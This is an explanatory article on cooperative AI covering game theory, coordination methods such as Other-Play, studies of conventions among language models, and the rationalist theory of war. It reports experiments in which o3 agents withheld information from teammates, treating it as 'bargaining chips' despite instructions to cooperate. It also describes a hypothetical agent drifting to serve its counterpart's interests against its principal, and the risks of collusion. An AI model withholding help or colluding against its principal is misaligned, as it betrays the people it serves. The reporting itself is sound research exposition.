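# Cooperative AI and how cooperation between differing systems fails: hostility, miscoordination and assimilation

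## What cooperative AI studies and where it came from

Cooperative AI is a research programme on how agents can improve their joint welfare, especially when their objectives, knowledge or concepts differ. The agents may be machines, people, firms or states. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They argued that AI research had concentrated on making single systems intelligent and should now also address social intelligence, the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face.

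Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy surgical gloves from a supplier, whose own agent comes from a different developer. The hospital could get the same gloves elsewhere for $100 a case, and the supplier breaks even at $80, so any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The agents could still fail to agree, because neither knows the other side's figure or can inspect the other's program, and each works for someone who would like the whole $20 difference.

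The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals from a charity that funds the field, says that most multi-agent cases today involve teams of agents under a single actor, and that agents of different actors are only beginning to interact on shared infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) forecasts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon communicate, negotiate and transact.

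### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of objectives, so the hospital, the supplier and their programs are all agents. Mathematically, an objective is represented by a utility, a number for each outcome that is higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI agent acts, so the hospital is its program's principal. Cooperation is joint action that leaves each participant better off, by its own objective, than acting separately. A sale at $90 is cooperation, and so is a sale at $99, though the supplier then gets nearly all the benefit.

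Suppose the two programs settle on $90, which gives each side a gain of $10 a case. Each program must now keep the agreement or cheat on it, before it can tell what the other has done. The supplier's agent can ship second-rate gloves, which saves the supplier $5 a case and costs the hospital $15 in waste. The hospital's agent can hold back payment for months, which is worth $5 a case to the hospital and costs the supplier $15. In units of $10, with the hospital's payoff first, the four possible outcomes are these:

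| | Supplier's agent keeps | Supplier's agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital's agent keeps** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Hospital's agent cheats** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the supplier's agent keeps the agreement, the hospital's agent gets 1.5 by cheating and 1 by keeping it. If the supplier's agent cheats, the hospital's agent gets 0 by cheating and −0.5 by keeping the agreement. The hospital's agent therefore does better by cheating in both cases. The same is true of the supplier's agent, so both cheat and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had kept the agreement. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and Dafoe and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate it.

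An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium in the table. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available change would make one agent better off without making another worse off, and every outcome in the table except mutual cheating is efficient in this sense. Efficiency does not measure fairness, so the outcome in which the supplier gets 1.5 and the hospital loses 0.5 still counts as efficient. Dafoe and colleagues use the same idea to define cooperation as reaching a mutually beneficial outcome when a worse one was open to the agents. The term does not apply where no worse outcome is possible.

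The prisoner's dilemma is one of a wider family of games called social dilemmas, which Clifton (2020) defines in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. In his definition, each agent gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect (cheat, in the glove case). An agent gets T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of T − R (which Clifton calls greed) and P − S (which he calls fear) is positive. The condition 2R > T + S means that agents do better on average by always cooperating than by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom. In the glove sale, greed and fear are both 0.5, so each agent has a reason to cheat even if it is certain that the other won't.

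Some failures involve no temptation at all. The order says "deliver by 03/04", which one program's developer trained it to read as 3 April and the other's as 4 March. Neither principal cares which convention the programs use, as long as they use the same one:

| | Supplier's agent reads day first | Supplier's agent reads month first |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital's agent reads day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
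| **Hospital's agent reads month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game with two equilibria in which each agent plays a definite strategy, and both are efficient. Even if both agents have good will, they can fail to coordinate because each may aim for a different equilibrium.

The date game is a common-interest setting because both agents rank every outcome alike. In a mixed-motive setting, their rankings partly agree and partly clash. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma and the haggling over the glove price, where a higher price benefits one principal at the other's expense, but both lose if the talks collapse. In pure conflict, whatever helps one agent hurts the other, so cooperation is impossible. Such games are uncommon. Dafoe and colleagues point to a standard classification of games with two players and two actions each. It contains 144 distinct games when payoffs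 are reduced to rankings, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest.

### Where the programme came from

Computer scientists had studied groups of interacting programs for decades before anyone spoke of cooperative AI. In the 1970s and 1980s they mostly simulated these groups, as Dafoe and colleagues recount. From the 1990s they also built such groups to solve problems that inherently involve many decision-makers, such as auctions, disaster response and automated negotiation. Kraus argued in 1997 that this research should study agents with mixed motives as well as those with common interests. Panait and Luke's 2005 review of machine learning for cooperating agents still dealt mostly with agents that share a goal.

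Deep learning then shifted attention to the opposite extreme, games of pure conflict. Its celebrated victories came in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft II, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. These games suit researchers because a player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, but nobody can learn to cooperate in them. To measure the imbalance, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations of multi-agent work were to pure-conflict games, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. The team concede that keywords are a rough proxy, but the gap is wide.

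A second line of work started from worry about catastrophe. In January 2020, Clifton published a research agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, on how to prevent disastrous failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems or among the people who use them. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton gives two reasons for treating this as a new problem. First, the losses from a failed bargain may grow with the power of the bargainers. Second, machines may differ from people and states in how credibly they can commit themselves, how far they can modify themselves or build successors, and how well they can model one another. The agenda draws heavily on the study of war, especially why states fight when a settlement would have left both sides better off.

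Dafoe and colleagues finished their paper in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They had a first draft in August 2019, so the two agendas seem to have developed in parallel. Theirs is much broader, covering cooperation among people, among machines and between the two, and tools such as automatic translation as well as agents. They call it a bet that certain conversations between disciplines would be productive and were not happening. In 2021 Dafoe and several co-authors made the case to a general scientific audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground".

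The field then gained a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures and funds research, workshops, seminars and scholarships. Its trustees include Dafoe and Clifton, one from each line of work. Its stated policy is to favour capabilities that raise welfare in many settings over capabilities that are equally useful for deception or threats. Applications for the third round of its PhD fellowship, the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, are open until 20 December 2026.

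On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. It covers test environments for interacting agents, how networks of agents behave as a group, the protocols through which agents establish identity, reputation and commitments, and ways to monitor populations of agents already in use. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. Applications closed on 8 August, and the Foundation expects to tell applicants the outcome in autumn 2026. A news search in early October found no announcement of awards.

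### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues organise most of their agenda around what agents need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate each with self-driving cars and pair it with a small game in which the players do badly because it is missing.

In cooperative AI, an agent has understanding when it takes adequate account of the consequences of its actions, of what others will do, and of the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. A self-driving car needs to judge whether a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, or whether the driver in the next lane is hurrying to cross several lanes. Cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who assertively inch forward at a junction. In the matching game, two researchers each choose to work on problem C or D. One strictly prefers C,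 while the other is happy with either as long as they work together. The flexible researcher will pick C if they know their colleague's preference, but may otherwise pick D, in which case both lose.

Knowing each other's preferences often isn't enough for cooperation. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Even when both know this, there are two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares. Going for the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will do so too is above about 55 per cent. In Clifton's terms, the game involves fear but no greed. Communication solves the problem, because a hunter who announces "stag" to a partner who understands and believes the word has every reason to do as announced.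 On the road, the corresponding questions are whether the car can understand a police officer's wave, warn the cars behind it of debris, and exchange enough information with another brand's software for the two to drive in close convoy. Signals like these mean nothing without some common ground, which is what the parties know or accept, and know each other to know or accept.

Talking helps little in the prisoner's dilemma, because nothing about the game is hidden and each agent gains by promising to keep the agreement and then cheating. Commitment, a way to make a promise or a threat credible, could help. For example, car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B will make room only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane. Similarly, a driver who is blocking other cars while waiting for a parking space would gladly let them pass if their drivers could commit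 to not taking the space. The form of the commitment matters a good deal. If the hospital's agent commits to keeping the agreement no matter what, the supplier's agent cheats and gets 1.5. If the hospital's agent commits to keeping it if and only if the supplier's agent does, the supplier's agent gets 1 for keeping it and 0 for cheating, so it cooperates. Conditional commitments are much harder to construct, which is one reason people so often resort to contracts that every party must sign.

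Institutions are the rules that shape how a whole population behaves. They include conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, norms that people enforce by disapproval, and courts and constitutions. For cars, Dafoe and colleagues ask what congestion charge would serve drivers best, and whether a navigation app could assign routes that leave every driver better off than if each chose alone, while still giving each a reason to follow the app. An institution can also change the payoffs of a game. In the glove sale, a contract penalty of slightly more than $5 a case for cheating would make each side better off keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

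None of the four capabilities is good in itself. An agent that understands its counterpart and can commit credibly can also threaten it more effectively, and the paper devotes a section to coercion, exclusion and collusion.

### How it differs from alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making a machine's preferences match what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues place it largely outside cooperative AI, which they say takes "the fundamental preferences of agents as given". They describe the relation between a principal and its machine as vertical because the principal's wishes have priority. Cooperative AI mainly studies horizontal relations, among several principals whose preferences all count. Once alignment succeeds, a person's and their machine's interests fully coincide, which is an edge case among cooperation problems.

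The glove sale shows why success in alignment does not bring success in cooperation. Suppose both programs are perfectly aligned with principals who care only about money. They will cheat each other, because cheating is how a program faithfully serves such a principal in a prisoner's dilemma, and both principals will end up with nothing. Better alignment would not change this result, but a penalty clause, a conditional commitment, or the prospect of doing business again would.

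Cooperative AI and alignment research overlap, and both study how a machine can learn somebody's preferences. Alignment researchers also model the person and the machine as players in a cooperative game, but they give comparatively little attention to bargaining, trust and credible communication between parties of equal standing.

### Loose words and a taxonomy of failures

One aim of the 2020 paper was to establish a shared vocabulary. In *Cooperation as a Black Box*, Nandi and Eliott (2025) complain that researchers on multi-agent systems still use "cooperation" and "coordination" interchangeably. They collect inconsistent definitions of cooperation. One writer says agents cooperate when they share what they have learned or observed, others when they have the same utility function, and others when an agent voluntarily enters a relationship with another to reach a goal. Nandi and Eliott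 think this confusion does practical harm, since an observer who sees programs acting together may attribute good will to them when their designers merely gave them a common score to maximise. They offer no definitions of their own, but their complaint applies to some extent even to the founding paper, in which Dafoe's team say that the heart of cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" *coordination* problems and in the same passage list bargaining and trust among them.

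The most developed attempt to classify what can go wrong is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. It distinguishes three kinds of failure, based on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite having the same objective, as when the programs read the delivery date differently. Conflict is failure to cooperate with different objectives. The report uses the term very broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not Pareto-efficient, so it covers a failed glove sale as well as a war. Hostility is a plainer name for the same range, from withheld help to open fighting. Collusion is cooperation where there should have been competition, as when two suppliers' agents bidding for the hospital's order both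 hold out for $99.

Classifying the failures is useful because they have different prospects. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may do more damage. They also name seven risk factors behind such failures: information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another does not; network effects, where a small change in one part alters the behaviour of the whole; selection pressures, which can favour undesirable traits in training and in use; destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other; difficulty making credible commitments and earning trust; emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has; and the security weaknesses that arise when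 many agents interact.

The taxonomy does not include assimilation, in which joint action continues but one side's objectives have given way to the other's, without a bargain that the losing side would have accepted beforehand. It might be worth adding because the taxonomy sorts failures by whether objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed, which treats objectives as fixed when interaction can change them. Hammond and colleagues recognise this and discuss goals that become distorted as one agent delegates to the next, and competitive training that favours aggressive or deceptive dispositions. But they treat these as risk factors that can lead to one of the three failures, and a change of objectives need not lead to any failure that the agents themselves would notice.

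Suppose the hospital's agent keeps learning from its daily dealings with the supplier's agent, and after a year it rates offers by the supplier's profit. The two programs now agree within a second, at $100 a case. By their current objectives, they waste nothing, and they neither quarrel nor misunderstand each other. One could call this collusion, since the programs act together against the hospital's interests, and the taxonomy extends that term to agents that are jointly misaligned. One could also call it an ordinary alignment failure, which the report deliberately leaves aside. Both descriptions are fair, but they omit that the hospital's agent adopted its counterpart's objective through their dealings. A test of the hospital's agent alone, before the first negotiation, could easily miss this. Both descriptions also apply only when an agent has let down its principal, so neither covers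 a person or firm acting for itself whose aims give way in the same manner.

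## Miscoordination: failing together with the same goal

Miscoordination is the simplest way for cooperation to fail, because agents with the same objective have nothing to disagree about. Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as the extent to which the agents fall short of the best result for the whole group.

A failure counts as miscoordination only if the agents' objectives are identical, and symmetric objectives are not enough. Suppose the agents of two hospitals both want a supplier's last hundred cases of gloves. Each has the objective "get the gloves for my hospital", but they rank the outcomes in opposite order, so they are rivals. Now suppose both agents buy for one hospital, which needs a single delivery and has no room for two. Both prefer one order to two or none, and neither cares which of them places it. If both order, or if each leaves the job to the other, they have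 miscoordinated.

People seldom have exactly the same objective. Two players on a team both want to win the match, but each may also want to score the winning point. A developer can give two programs identical objectives, and Hammond and colleagues think this is most likely when one principal splits a task among several agents. Agents of different principals sometimes have nearly the same objective. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road would both lose far more from a collision than either could gain by risky overtaking.

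As in the stag hunt, agents that can talk can easily coordinate if one announces its plan and the others adapt to it. Miscoordination therefore persists mainly where messages are too slow or use too many resources, or where the agents don't realise they need to coordinate. For example, the hospital's two buying agents won't discuss who should order if neither knows that the other has the same job.

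### The lever game

The two programs that read the delivery date differently each had to guess which of several good joint plans the other would follow, a problem called equilibrium selection.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. Nine levers are worth 1.0 points and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if both pull the same lever. If neither player chooses at random, the game has ten equilibria, one for each lever.

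Developers usually train agents for such a game by self-play, in which a learning program controls both players and improves them together. One pair might settle on the fourth lever and earn 1.0 every time. Another developer's pair might settle on the seventh and do equally well. If the two developers then swap partners, both new pairs earn nothing. On average, agents that settle separately on one of the nine better levers match one time in nine and earn about 0.11, while two agents that both pull the odd lever earn 0.9 every time.

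The odd lever is a good choice even for an agent that is quite unsure what its partner will do. If the partner pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, the odd lever yields 0.9q on average and any other lever yields (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is better whenever q is above about 11 per cent.

Hu and colleagues turn this into a general method based on symmetry. A symmetry of a game is a way of relabelling its situations and actions that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, swapping any of the nine better levers with each other leaves the payoffs unchanged, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever does not. Strangers who share no names for the levers have no way to agree on one of the nine.

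Self-play looks for strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, so each agent trains with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now has a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and scores 0.11 on average. No shuffle moves the odd lever, so an agent that always pulls it scores 0.9. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents chose the odd lever and still scored 0.9 with new partners, while self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

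A short proof shows that Other-Play suits agents that haven't trained together. If both players relabel their strategies in the same way, their score doesn't change. Shuffling only the partner's labels therefore gives the same average score as shuffling both players' labels independently, and two agents with no shared names are in the same position as players whose labels have been shuffled independently. So if one developer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The developers need to agree on a way of training, but not on a strategy, and they don't even need to know which game their agents will play.

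The proof assumes that labels carry no shared meaning, which is often false for people. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York would go to meet. People can often solve such problems by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out because of what they both know. Two people facing a row of levers might both pull the leftmost one. Other-Play doesn't use such clues, and its users must also specify the game's symmetries.

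### From Hanabi to language models

Hu and colleagues tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's hand except their own. The players must build five stacks, one for each colour, in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. They have a limited supply of hints, which they use to tell a partner about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. Self-play agents become very good at the game, partly by inventing private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card.

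The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player during training. A code that depends on blue then fails, because the partner may see the same hint as red. For each of four training methods, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with different networks and random starting points, and paired them with each other. One addition they tried was an exercise, designed for the game, in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable.

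| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with a training partner are almost the same in every row, so they don't predict how well an agent will play with a stranger. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, but Other-Play needs only the game's symmetries and can be used elsewhere. Other-Play also left some codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled.

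The team then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. On identical decks, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three, even though it had no training on human play. But the test was small, and 45 per cent of the Other-Play agent's games still ended early because the players had used up their permitted mistakes.

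Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training. Much of the later work trains an agent with a varied population of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, in which developers train several pairs and save copies from the start, middle and end of training. The agent then trains with these copies, so it also meets unskilled partners. Hu and colleagues had tried a population method in Hanabi without success. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues argue that varied partners still often fail to prepare an agent for new ones. Their method blocks off parts of the game during training to expose the agent to a wider range of poor play.

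Other recent methods give agents more cues for coordinating. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) argue that symmetry methods prevent bad conventions but don't supply good ones, so they encourage agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to infer where a partner is and how it tends to behave when the partner keeps moving out of sight. Both teams report better coordination with unfamiliar partners.

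Language models can play a game from a written description without training on it, and the words of the description may supply focal points. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use this advantage. In one of its nine games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can remove the wall by giving up 5, which guarantees the pair a total of 5, or switch a light on or off without penalty. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

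The light would be worth 10 if both players knew whether "on" meant cat or dog. They can't discuss it beforehand, so Bob has to guess, which earns 0 on average, and Alice should remove the wall instead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better, but still chose "on" for cat because this was the usual way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it natural for "on" to mean dog. Mixed pairs of models scored well below 5.

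Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob. Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the rate at which it removed the wall fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

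These results are evidence against Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will fade as models become more capable. However, they apply mainly to agents that cannot talk freely, since a single sentence from Alice would have solved the game. Hayler and colleagues also found a fairly easy remedy. When they gave all the agents the same short statement of general principles for coordination, much as the users of Other-Play agree on a training method, the agents consistently took the safe 5.

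### Conventions that clash and conventions that spread

A convention solves the selection problem for those who share it, but it can cause trouble when they meet someone with a different one. Hammond and colleagues simulated such a meeting on a two-lane road. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring drivers to move left. As an ambulance approached from behind, a vision model described each scene in words, and each copy chose a manoeuvre without communicating with the other.

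The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 when driven by copies without the extra training. A high failure rate was likely because the researchers had taught the two copies to move to opposite sides. The experiment also lacked a pair trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown how much the extra training harmed the models' driving in general. Hammond and colleagues caution that real vehicles have complex sensors and continuous controls.

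Conventions can also arise without anyone designing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), using populations of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. They repeatedly drew two agents at random to play a naming game in which each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a larger group.

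Every population came to use a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds per agent, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Agreement also emerged among 200 agents and with 26 letters to choose from. However, different runs could settle on different letters, so two populations that had each agreed on a letter could still miscoordinate when they met.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. Agents with memory nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, but by the third round they chose M about 56 per cent of the time because they treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M in 85 per cent of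 cases, while after the opposite sequence it returned to Q in only 45 per cent. Repeated interaction turned the small imbalance towards M into a preference of the whole population, which a test of a single agent's first move would not have detected.

Ashery and colleagues then let populations agree on one of two letters and added committed agents that always used the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, a majority, for Llama 2. It also depended on which letter was established, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of around 25 per cent. The extremes aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents were tested with a shorter memory and a different time limit. Even so, the range is too wide to assume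 that the human threshold applies to a population of language models.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Ashery and colleagues mention in their supplementary notes that agents sometimes accepted a loss to reduce a partner's score, although both players always received the same payoff. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) examined similar behaviour more systematically in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Their game has no clashing conventions or hidden preferences, and agents can talk as much as they like.

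Ten copies of one model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, initially divided among the agents, and a public directory shows who holds each piece. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces and earning $10,000. Agents can send as many messages and pieces as they want, and they keep a copy of whatever they send. The instructions tell them all to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue.

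The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. This takes two rounds per task, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed the policy finished 204. The researchers ran eight models from 2025 five times each, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79 per cent of the program's total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. General ability had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

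A low score could mean that agents wouldn't help or that they couldn't do the work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks. The researchers also searched the agents' private written reasoning for mentions of withholding information, putting their own tasks first or using information as leverage.

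| Model | Normal game (% of ceiling) | Requests automated (% of ceiling) | Answers automated (% of ceiling) | Private notes with such language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
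| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting and submitting. The first three models in the table show the reverse pattern. They scored above 90 per cent when answers came automatically and below 20 per cent when they had to supply the answers themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models deliberately withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, whose notes call pieces of information bargaining chips and propose waiting for replies before sending anything, although the game has no market.

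The evidence of deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini, whose notes contain almost no such language. Its score also fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system automated its requests, which deliberate withholding doesn't easily explain. Even for o3, refusal to share can't be the whole explanation. With requests automated, its agents still answered 62 per cent of them, and they submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they held every piece.

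Two of the remedies help to separate the explanations. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while spelling out the best policy in the instructions, with no change in payoffs, raised it to 63. For GPT-5-mini, the explicit policy helped more than the bonus (a gain of 99 per cent against 75), so at least part of the problem may have been a failure to work out the best policy.

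Whether any of this is miscoordination depends on what one takes the agents' objective to be. If it is the one given in the instruction, all ten agents share it and fall far short of the best result, which meets the definition. Yet there was only one sensible plan, and the agents had every means of agreeing on it. Judged by their choices, o3's agents look more like traders, each looking after its own revenue. On that reading, their objectives differ, and withholding help is a mild form of hostility.

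The second reading fits o3 better, because an agent that was already maximising group revenue would not have needed a bonus. This evidence is not conclusive, since the bonus may also have worked as a hint that sharing was wanted. Self-interest also doesn't fully explain the behaviour. An agent that cares only about its own revenue neither gains nor loses by sending a piece, unless others make their help conditional on it. Universal sharing and universal withholding are therefore both equilibria, which creates the same selection problem as in the lever game, and a small payment for sharing removes it. GPT-4.1-mini fits neither reading well, because it did badly even when the system answered all its requests. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures through incompetence separately from miscoordination and conflict, since an agent that can't carry out a plan may fail whatever its objective is.

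## Hostility: why agents with different objectives fight when a deal would be better

o3's agents withheld information in the simulated company, but hostility can be much more severe and lead to strikes, lawsuits and wars. Much of the theory comes from the study of war, where the losses are largest and the failure to agree is hardest to explain.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why rational leaders ever fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they would be better off reaching the same final settlement without a war. An explanation of war must therefore show what kept the two sides from a settlement that both preferred, not just that each side expected to gain more from war than it would lose.

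### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want something worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, B wins it otherwise, and each side loses 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These two payoffs are the disagreement point, meaning what each side expects if they reach no deal. They add up to 80, so a peaceful split has 20 more to share. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting, since B gets more than 30.

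In general, if the stake is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the two sides lose c_A and c_B by fighting, whoever wins, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of these losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The range also exists when one side is much stronger, although the weaker side then gets a smaller share.

Fearon's proof makes three assumptions. The first is that A has a true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side is fond of gambling, so each likes a sure half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The third is that the stake can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range.

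### Hidden strength

Now suppose that A is either weak, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.9 chance, and that only A knows which. B makes a single offer, and A accepts it or fights. If A is weak, it will accept 50, but if A is strong, it expects 80 from a fight and won't accept less.

B can sensibly offer A either 80 or 50. Offering 80 guarantees peace and leaves B with 20. If B offers 50, a weak A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A fights, and B's expected payoff from the fight is 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. If q is the probability that A is weak, offering 50 has an expected payoff of 50q for B, which is more than 20 when q is above 0.4. In that case B offers 50, and the two fight if A is strong.

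When weak and strong are equally likely, the low offer gives B 25 on average, and half of all such disputes end in a fight. Each fight wastes 20, even though B and a strong A would both have preferred any split that gave A between 80 and 100. The risk is still rational for B because the high offer would give a weak A 30 more than it would have accepted.

A strong A would want to say so, but a weak A would gain 30 by making the same claim, so B has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon therefore argues that private information causes war only when there is also an incentive to misrepresent it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

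A signal is more convincing if a weaker or less determined side would not dare send it. Mobilising troops can work this way because it creates a real danger of war, which a determined state fears less. Rational leaders may therefore risk a war that nobody wants to show that they would fight.

Sometimes a side could prove its strength, but doing so would weaken its position. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 per cent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but it could not have corrected the Russian estimate without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

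Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. It suggests that such agents could sometimes solve the problem by making copies of themselves, which would inspect each other and report back only what the agents needed to reach a bargain.

Fearon was unsure how often hidden military strength explains real wars. If it often did, we would expect leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He thought leaders with the same information might reach different conclusions because war is so complex.

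### Promises that nobody can enforce

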